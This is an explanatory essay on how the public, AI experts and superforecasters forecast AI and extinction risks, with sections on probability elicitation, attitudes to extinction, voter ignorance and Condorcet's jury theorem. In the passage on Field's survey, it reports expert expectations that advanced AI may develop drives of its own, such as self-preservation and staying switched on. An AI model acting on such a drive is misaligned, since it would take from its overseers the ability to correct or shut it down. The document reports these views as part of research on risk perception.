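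The groups' forecasts were much closer for the near future. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any AI system could complete with 80% success took a human about 1.5 hours. All three groups expected this to at least double by the end of 2026, with medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

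The published highlights of the ninth wave include forecasts of a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. The public was less alarmed than the experts about this event, whereas the graduates had been more alarmed than the specialists about nuclear extinction. Any claim that voters exaggerate or overlook danger therefore has to specify the technology and the size of the disaster.

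The public gave lower forecasts of disaster but was not more favourable to AI. Only 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. People may dislike what AI does to work or relationships without expecting it to cause a major accident. Politicians who respond to public unease about AI may therefore be responding to something other than the risk of catastrophe.

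AI could also threaten humanity's prospects without killing anyone, if it made a tyranny permanent. The ninth wave had no question about that, but it had one about authoritarian governments among the world's ten largest economies, two of which, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. If AI progress is rapid, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, all currently democracies, would become authoritarian by 2040. This matters for proposals to reduce the public's power for the sake of safety, because AI may itself weaken democratic control.

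Another large survey of experts in 2026 produced much more alarming headlines. For Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

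Four years earlier, the tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two groups defined a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the Delphi panel counted more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Some researchers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at $10 trillion in losses, a hundred times the panel's figure. A voter who reads an accurate report that experts expect an AI "catastrophe" could easily come away with the mistaken belief that they expect something close to extinction.

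### How good a yardstick the experts are

Experts are most convincing as a benchmark when they have data. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. That is below the limit of about 0.009% for the same period inferred from the long survival of the human genus. Karger took this as evidence that the experts didn't simply inflate every small probability.

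They had no such record for AI, and their answers varied widely. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The superforecasters' highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. Seven of the 163 participants who answered gave a probability of zero. A member of the public who says 0.1% and another who says 50% can each find an AI expert who agrees. Unless the experts can show why one part of this range is right, neither answer contradicts the best available evidence.

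Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views through debate. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, which shrank the gap from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger cautioned that news during the tournament might have caused even this change.

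Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they ran little risk of embarrassment over forecasts that nobody could check for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding could also arise if these people sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress.

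The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but their forecasts barely changed. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute, but even the best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

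The worried and sceptical groups agreed on more than their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by then. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. The timing matters for elected governments, which have to choose between acting now and leaving the problem to their successors.

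The choice of experts may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the tournament report quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider existential risk a top priority. People who already worry about these dangers are more likely to join, and members hear each other's estimates, so the experts' forecasts may be less independent than one would expect from the number of experts.

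The selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join a long forecasting exercise. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. There were also doubts about how much some of the experts knew. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

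Events have since tested some of the shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the probabilities they gave to what actually happened show:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
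| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

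The public was much less accurate, with an average score 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant's. That would put the typical graduate at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is better evidence of misjudgement than any gap between public and expert forecasts for 2100, because it compares the public's forecasts with what happened rather than with experts' opinions. However, individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so a panel of experts is a better guide than a single expert.

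The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts of existential risk were all close to zero, so the results cannot show whether the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth. The reciprocal scores support the lower figure, since the fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction from AI. But this group had only five members, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away.

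Disagreement among AI experts also reflects differences in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could always switch it off. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Despite this split, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

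The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including staying switched on. Field concludes that many experts lack basic knowledge of the arguments in AI safety. But a lack of worry could also cause the lack of knowledge, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to study it. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the other experts about the practical side of machine learning.

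In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The public will therefore tend to look complacent about AI in a survey that recruits its experts from safety programmes, and alarmist in one that recruits them from industry. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the sample cannot show how common each view is.

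## Experiments on small probabilities, huge losses and public priorities

The college graduates' median forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the tournament's organisers later listed some events with known probabilities and asked the same people to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first figure implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. Voters can overestimate or underestimate a probability only if they have some stable belief about it, and these answers suggest that many people have none.

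### Asking for odds instead of percentages

Some accounts of this experiment give the second answer as 1 in 30 million. That figure is for extinction from AI alone, as Karger explained in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

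The lower figures may be no more accurate. The tournament's experts and superforecasters put extinction from causes outside human control at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If they are roughly right, an estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is hundreds of times too low.

The organisers changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the drop. The first was the response format. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 5 and 95, so 1% may feel like the bottom of the scale, whereas people mostly hear "1 in X" about lotteries and other remote chances. The second was the list of about ten examples, which included a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. Someone who thought extinction less likely than a lightning death now had a reason to write a number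 above 300,000.

In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggested that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be saying that the risk is very low. As a similar example, he cited an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

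Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested how to separate the effects of the two changes. One group would see the same rare events with their probabilities written as percentages. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as dying in a car accident, which has a 1-in-100 lifetime chance.

Persoskie and Downs (2015) had already run similar experiments on more ordinary hazards in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. They asked for estimates on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and showed some participants the probabilities of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates. The comparisons did not reduce that effect, but they did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both changes in the tournament's experiment could therefore have contributed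 to the 750,000-fold drop, although these studies don't show how much each contributed.

People also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) found that people overestimate health risks written in this form. The tournament's result went in the opposite direction, but its graduates had to produce a probability, while the participants in the 2018 study were reading one. A graduate who made the same mistake might have chosen a huge X to express great alarm.

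Nobody has reported the same test on the experts or the superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a weaker effect could still be very large. If the change of format cut the AI experts' 3% by only a factor of a thousand, their median would be about 1 in 33,000. The doubt about the public's estimates therefore also applies to the expert and superforecaster estimates that researchers compare them with.

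Despite the change, the median for AI stayed at a similar fraction of the median for all causes, 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. These are ratios of separate medians, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people have a steadier sense of how dangers compare than of how likely each one is.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. A single good guess is weak evidence, but researchers can use events with known rates to test which way of asking works best. The institute has begun such experiments.

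According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from a 0.000001% chance, governments should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A reader of the post objected that people who confuse the two probably mostly overstate the risk, writing 0.001% when they mean 0.000001%. If so, the precautionary rule would correct for understated risks, an error that people rarely make.

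People's stated probabilities can also change in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. A poll taken before the talk would have been a poor guide to the same people's answers after it. However, changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not a sign of irrationality, and people who attend such an event are not typical voters.

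### Fear and experience

Cass Sunstein uses "probability neglect" for a different problem. He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

He draws on an experiment that the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20 or a risk of a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance of losing the money rose from 1% to 99%, the median amount rose from $1 to $18. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. The choices were hypothetical. The same paper also found that people were more likely to prefer a kiss from a film star to cash when the chance of getting either was only 1%, but the Many Labs 2 project repeated that experiment with thousands of people in 2018 and did not reproduce the effect.

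If people do neglect probability, the effect on policy will depend on how easily they can picture the danger. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case with a DNA match. They gave more weight to the defendant's claim of coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. By the same reasoning, voters could overreact to nuclear war, which most people have seen in films and photographs, and barely react to a pathogen that nobody has built yet.

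Extinction also threatens everybody at once, which may make it feel less personal. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, confirmed an earlier finding that people think a threat is less likely to harm them when it threatens a larger group. People make this mistake even when they have just read the probability. The study used two health threats, so applying it to extinction is a guess.

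Explaining a danger in detail could backfire too. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely after reading the probability of each way it could happen, perhaps because each number is small. A writer who lists ten routes to catastrophe might therefore reassure readers instead of alarming them. However, *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect.

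Participants in all these experiments were told the odds. Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn about risks from what happens to them and to people they know, and this can reverse their response to rare events. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the people who read these numbers chose it. Other participants had to discover the outcomes by pressing buttons as often as they liked, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

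The choice resembles paying for prevention, since it sets a small certain cost against a rare large loss. Many people who learned from experience had never seen the large loss. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight for each option, and the chance of missing a 10% event in seven tries is 48%. Later studies confirmed that people choose differently when they learn from experience than when they read a description, but the average difference across many experiments is much smaller than in this one.

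The same person can also make both mistakes at once. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports experiments in which participants chose as if a rare event were less likely than it was, but overestimated its probability when asked. Accurate descriptions did not remove this contradiction, though rewards for accuracy reduced it. Similarly, a voter might tell a pollster that the chance of extinction is 5% but vote as if it were zero, because it has never happened. If many voters did this, the public would seem alarmist in polls but complacent in elections.

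### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Expected loss depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability, and people often respond weakly to size. In the standard demonstration of this scope insensitivity, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

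This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored the numbers. The researchers had also told the three groups that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared more about the species than about individual birds had little reason to pay more for the larger number. Many other surveys have found that people pay more to prevent a larger harm, although the increase is often less than proportional.

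In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans judged extinction to be bad. Asked whether humanity needs to prevent it, they gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to say that reducing the risk was more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4 out of 7). But when Coleman and colleagues had people rank it against such issues, it came sixth of eight.

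The main studies adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes:

- **A:** no catastrophe
- **B:** a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population
- **C:** a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked only these people whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large, because it covers 80% of the population and the second covers 20%. Parfit thought the second was greater, because only C destroys humanity's whole future.

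Without further prompting, most people disagreed with Parfit. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. The researchers call this finding extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
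| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebras and the sterilisation were meant to weaken participants' focus on immediate suffering. Both raised the share in Britain, but the effect of sterilisation in the United States was small enough to be due to chance. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% with no further information and 77% with the utopia.

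Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. A typical existential risk researcher and a typical voter may therefore disagree about how bad extinction would be even when they agree on every probability.

Schubert and colleagues think the public's answer partly reflects a failure to consider the long-term consequences. A short reminder to consider them roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests many people had not thought of humanity's lost future. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit, though the link was fairly weak, with odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States.

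The researchers also used only a reminder to think about the long term, and none to think harder about the billions of deaths in a near-extinction. Some participants may have guessed from this which answer the researchers expected. Even so, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans thought that the first 80% mattered more.

Those people may have a coherent moral view. Parfit's answer is easiest to defend if it is good to bring new happy people into existence, and philosophers disagree about that. The public has no firm view either. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, close to the midpoint. Someone can consistently rank the two catastrophes close together if they care about people who exist, or will exist anyway, but see no loss in people never being born.

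The utopia version also changed the facts by describing a future without war, crime or depression, which most people don't expect. In the first study, the average participant thought the future would be about as good as the present if humanity survived. Participants who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. So they disagree with existential risk researchers partly about what the future will be like, and neither side can check its forecast.

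The dispute affects policy less than it might seem, because both views support preventing a major nuclear war. They differ on whether to spend money on making a catastrophe less likely or on making sure that a few people survive it. Remote refuges, for example, would do almost nothing for most people now alive, but would be very valuable if the future of the species is what matters.

### Priorities across 100 risks

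The experiments so far show that values influence how people rank two catastrophes. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman tested whether values or mistaken beliefs do more to explain what voters want their government to prevent. He chose 100 risks, including all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and others from scholars' lists of possible catastrophes. The survey therefore covered cancer and bicycle accidents as well as nuclear war, asteroids and AI.

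Answering questions about all 100 risks would be tiring, so each of the 3,000 American participants compared random pairs. Each person made 60 comparisons, in sets of 15 that covered a single attribute. In one set, participants might choose which risk had killed more Americans the year before, and in another, which one the federal government should spend more money to reduce. The nine attributes also included how unfair a risk is to its victims and how much responsibility the government has for reducing it. A risk's score on an attribute is the share of its comparisons in which participants chose it. Each risk had about 400 comparisons on each attribute, so the scores give a fairly precise ranking for the whole group, but they show little about any individual's views.

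People knew quite well which risks kill more Americans. The correlation between the scores for deaths and the actual numbers, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individuals picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Party and college education made no clear difference.

This result and older research that appears to contradict it can both be true. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Suppose one hazard kills 10 people a year and another kills 100,000, and a voter thinks the numbers are 1,000 and 20,000. The voter has ranked them correctly but believes the second is 20 times as deadly as the first, when it is 10,000 times as deadly. Friedman's method would count this answer as correct, and he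 acknowledges that it cannot detect errors in absolute size.

Knowing which risks were deadlier had little effect on how people wanted the government to spend money. Perceived harm accounted for 33% of the variation in spending priorities. Once Friedman took account of judgements about fairness and government responsibility, he could explain 83%. He also ran a regression, which estimates the link between priority and each attribute while holding the others constant:

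| Attribute | Change in priority score for a 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Unfairness to victims | 4.1 points |
| Government's responsibility | 3.4 points |
| Likelihood of getting worse in future | 1.8 points |
| Harm in the past year | 1.1 points |

The result for harm was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Friedman found the same pattern when he analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, and when he divided people by education, race, gender or scientific reasoning.

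People ranked terrorism, for example, third for spending but only 51st for deaths, near tornadoes and bicycle accidents, so they didn't prioritize it because they thought it killed huge numbers of Americans. They ranked it second for unfairness, behind child abuse, and second for government responsibility, behind nuclear war. Friedman also asked where an extra $1 billion should go, because voters might support current spending on terrorism in the belief that it keeps deaths low. The ranking for the extra money was almost identical to the original spending ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

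The study found correlations, and people may first decide what they want the government to do and then find a moral reason for it. The questions about responsibility and spending are also similar, so it is not surprising that the answers agree. People did not treat them as the same question, however, since nuclear war ranked first for responsibility but only 21st for spending.

Better information about death tolls would probably change voters' priorities very little for most of the risks in the survey, because most people who want more money spent on fighting terrorism than on preventing falls already know that falls kill more people.

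### From familiar risks to extinction

Friedman gives several reasons to expect people to have accurate beliefs about public risks. They have to judge such risks to choose a job or a car, they hear about them from doctors, and they can see that more of their neighbours die of cancer than of terrorism. None of this helps them judge the risk of extinction. Most of the survey's evidence that people know about risks also concerns deaths in the previous year. People correctly answered that asteroid collisions and nuclear war had killed nobody, but they could know that without having any idea how likely either is next year.

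The survey's question about disaster potential comes closer. It asked which of two risks could do more harm to Americans in a particularly disastrous year. The table shows where six possible catastrophes ranked among the 100 risks.

| Risk | Deaths last year | Disaster potential | Unfairness | Government's responsibility | Spending priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological terrorism | 85 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
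| Nuclear war | 98 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Pandemics | 82 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| Climate change | 89 | 61 | 78 | 28 | 38 |
| AI | 96 | 97 | 93 | 69 | 88 |
| Asteroid collision | 99 | 85 | 94 | 83 | 97 |

Heart disease came first for disaster potential, and drunk driving came fourth, just ahead of nuclear war. The scores at the top were close, so the exact order means little. But a nuclear war could kill a large part of the population in a day, while deaths from drunk driving vary little from year to year. Asteroids came far below tornadoes. Some people may have thought the question was about what could realistically happen, which would explain the low rank for asteroids but not why drunk driving ranked so far above pandemics. Friedman's data are therefore evidence that people misjudge extreme losses but know ordinary ones well.

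These errors might also have little effect on spending, since disaster potential did not clearly predict priorities in the main regression, though it did have a detectable effect in a second analysis that allowed for differences between individuals. The ranks for AI and pandemics are also out of date, because Friedman ran the survey before COVID-19 and the release of ChatGPT. Concern about AI has since risen in YouGov's polls.

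The influence of blame and responsibility is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on familiarity. Participants ranked biological terrorism and pandemics almost equally for deaths, but ranked terrorism 23 places higher for spending. They also thought terrorism had more disaster potential, so blame cannot be the whole explanation. If it is a large part, voters will be more willing to pay for protection against a terrorist releasing a pathogen than against a laboratory accidentally releasing the same one, even when they know that both are equally likely and would kill the same number of people.

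## Why voters may stay ignorant, and when their errors cancel out

The people in Friedman's survey knew roughly which risks kill more Americans, but few people seem to have a stable idea of how likely extinction is. Economists have two main explanations for why voters learn so little about such subjects, and both start from the fact that one vote rarely changes an election. Under some conditions, however, a large electorate chooses correctly even though most of its members know very little.

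### What a single vote is worth

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1957), gives the older explanation. Downs assumed that people gather information only while it is worth more to them than the time it takes. Information helps a voter pick the better party, but the voter's choice changes the result only if the other votes are exactly tied. For most citizens, studying politics to vote well is therefore a waste of time, however much they would lose if the wrong party won. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance.

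Suppose that 10 million other people vote, and that the better party is equally likely to get any number of their votes between 4.5 million and 5.5 million. Only one of these million or so results is a tie, so one more vote has about a 1-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. If the better party's policies are worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected gain from voting correctly is

$10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 cent.

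A threat to the voter's own life barely changes this. If a voter values survival at $10 million, and the better party would cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, the right result is again worth $10,000 to that voter and the right vote is worth one cent.

An informed vote is worth much more to a voter who cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 10 million voters, the total is $100 billion, and one vote's expected contribution is $100,000. Someone who cared about strangers only 1% as much as about themselves would still value that contribution at about $1,000, which is a reason to read up on the subject. Few people seem to act on this, perhaps because of scope insensitivity.

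Even a public-spirited voter may leave the work of becoming informed to others. Downs treats a well-informed electorate as a benefit that all voters enjoy whether or not they contribute, and that none of them can produce alone (passage from his book, quoted by DBx 2017 on the blog Cafe Hayek).

Critics doubt that voters' ignorance is a calculated choice. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) objects that most voters do not realise how little one vote counts. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that people's behaviour suggests they do. Poll taxes, which made people pay to vote, greatly reduced turnout, although anyone who expected to decide the election should have paid gladly.

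The dispute affects which remedy would work. If voters don't notice that they are ignorant, better schooling and easier access to facts should help. But the legal scholar Ilya Somin reported in Cato Unbound that Americans' political knowledge has hardly risen in decades, despite more education and the arrival of the internet. This fits Downs's theory, because reading takes time even when it is free. Somin's *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* adds that ignorance was widespread during the extremely close 2000 presidential election. That fits the theory less well, unless voters knew that even a close national election almost never comes down to one vote.

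### Beliefs that cost nothing

Rational ignorance explains why people have no opinion on a subject, but not why people who have barely looked into it are often confident and angry. Caplan therefore proposed a second theory, rational irrationality. It assumes that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and that they give up a pleasant belief only when it becomes expensive. Caplan describes a largely unconscious process:

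1. On subjects where people have no emotional stake, they weigh the evidence normally.
2. Where one answer is more comforting or flattering, they stay alert for cases in which being wrong would cost them a lot.
3. If it would cost them little, they believe whatever feels best.
4. If it would cost them a lot, they think harder, and weigh the pain of losing the belief against the cost of keeping it.

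Voting puts almost everybody at the third step. The expected cost to a voter of a mistaken vote is the chance that it decides the election multiplied by the harm the wrong policy would do to that voter. In the example above, this was one cent. But if millions of people make the same mistake, the harm to society can still be enormous. Caplan compares this to air pollution, where drivers barely notice their own exhaust but have to breathe everyone else's.

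Caplan's economics students, for instance, get angry when they hear that pushing up wages can increase unemployment. But when they apply for a job, they don't ask for a million dollars a year. Offering people a bet has a similar effect, because they lose money if they're wrong. Nobody can sensibly bet on extinction, so beliefs about it lack that check.

Rulers, like voters, can hold false beliefs without suffering for them. Stalin backed a false theory of genetics that damaged Soviet farming, but he left the physicists alone because he wanted an atomic bomb. Caplan offers such cases as illustrations rather than proof.

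Both theories predict that people will know less about remote dangers than about prices or wages. Shoppers learn prices without trying, and those who get them wrong lose money. Downs pointed out that everyone picks up some free information from colleagues, newspapers and the radio, but very little of it concerns the safety of virus laboratories. A person who is wrong about that suffers no harm unless disaster strikes, and then those who were right suffer just as much.

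Familiarity with a subject gives voters only a limited advantage, though. People can know their own wage without knowing how a minimum wage affects employment, and Caplan found his main examples of voters' mistakes in economic policy. Voters do learn accurate facts about the economy from daily life that they can use to judge policy, but they have almost none about engineered pathogens.

Simple ignorance predicts guesses or no answer, while rational irrationality predicts confident errors in whichever direction people prefer. It is unclear which direction people prefer on extinction. Many would find it comforting to believe that disaster is impossible, but some of the believers in Billet and colleagues' study looked forward to the end of the world. The graduates' forecasts in the tournament depended heavily on the response format, which looks more like ignorance than attachment to a belief.

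### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a crowd of barely competent voters can be almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his conditions:

- The group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
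- The voters are independent, so that one voter's being right gives no information about whether another is.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If three voters are each right with probability 0.51, all three are right with probability 0.51³ = 0.133, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.51² × 0.49 = 0.382. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.515, slightly better than one voter alone.

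With 10,001 such voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 5,101, and a majority needs 5,001. The standard deviation is about 50 votes, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls at least about two standard deviations below the expected number, which happens about 2% of the time. If each voter is instead right with probability 0.49, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

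| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.51 | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

A majority of five independent experts, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time. The 10,001 ordinary voters would be right even more often, which is why defenders of democracy have found the theorem attractive as an answer to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

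The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a treaty would reduce the chance of nuclear war. Whether human extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people depends on values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers.

### What shared errors do to the result

Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other in the polling booth, but they do not make the votes independent. Voters follow the same news, use the same concepts and live through the same events. When this common background is misleading, many of them make the same mistake.

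Suppose that the news about a danger is sound 60% of the time and misleading 40% of the time. Each voter is right with probability 0.55 when the news is sound and 0.45 when it is misleading, which averages to 51% (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45). If 10,001 voters were each right 51% of the time independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time. But because they all depend on the same news, the majority is almost certain to be right when the news is sound and almost certain to be wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only 60% of the time. Adding another million voters would not help. The correlation between any two votes is only about 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small group.

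The majority can even do worse than a single voter. If the news is sound only 40% of the time, and voters are right with probability 0.75 when it is and 0.35 when it isn't, a single voter is again right 51% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 40% of the time.

Copying can do as much damage as bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a 51% chance of being right on their own, and each of the other voters has a 5% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, only about 48.5% of the others vote correctly, so the majority is almost always wrong. Copying therefore lowers the majority's overall reliability from 98% to about 51%, the same as the leader's. With a more reliable leader, the majority would be more reliable too.

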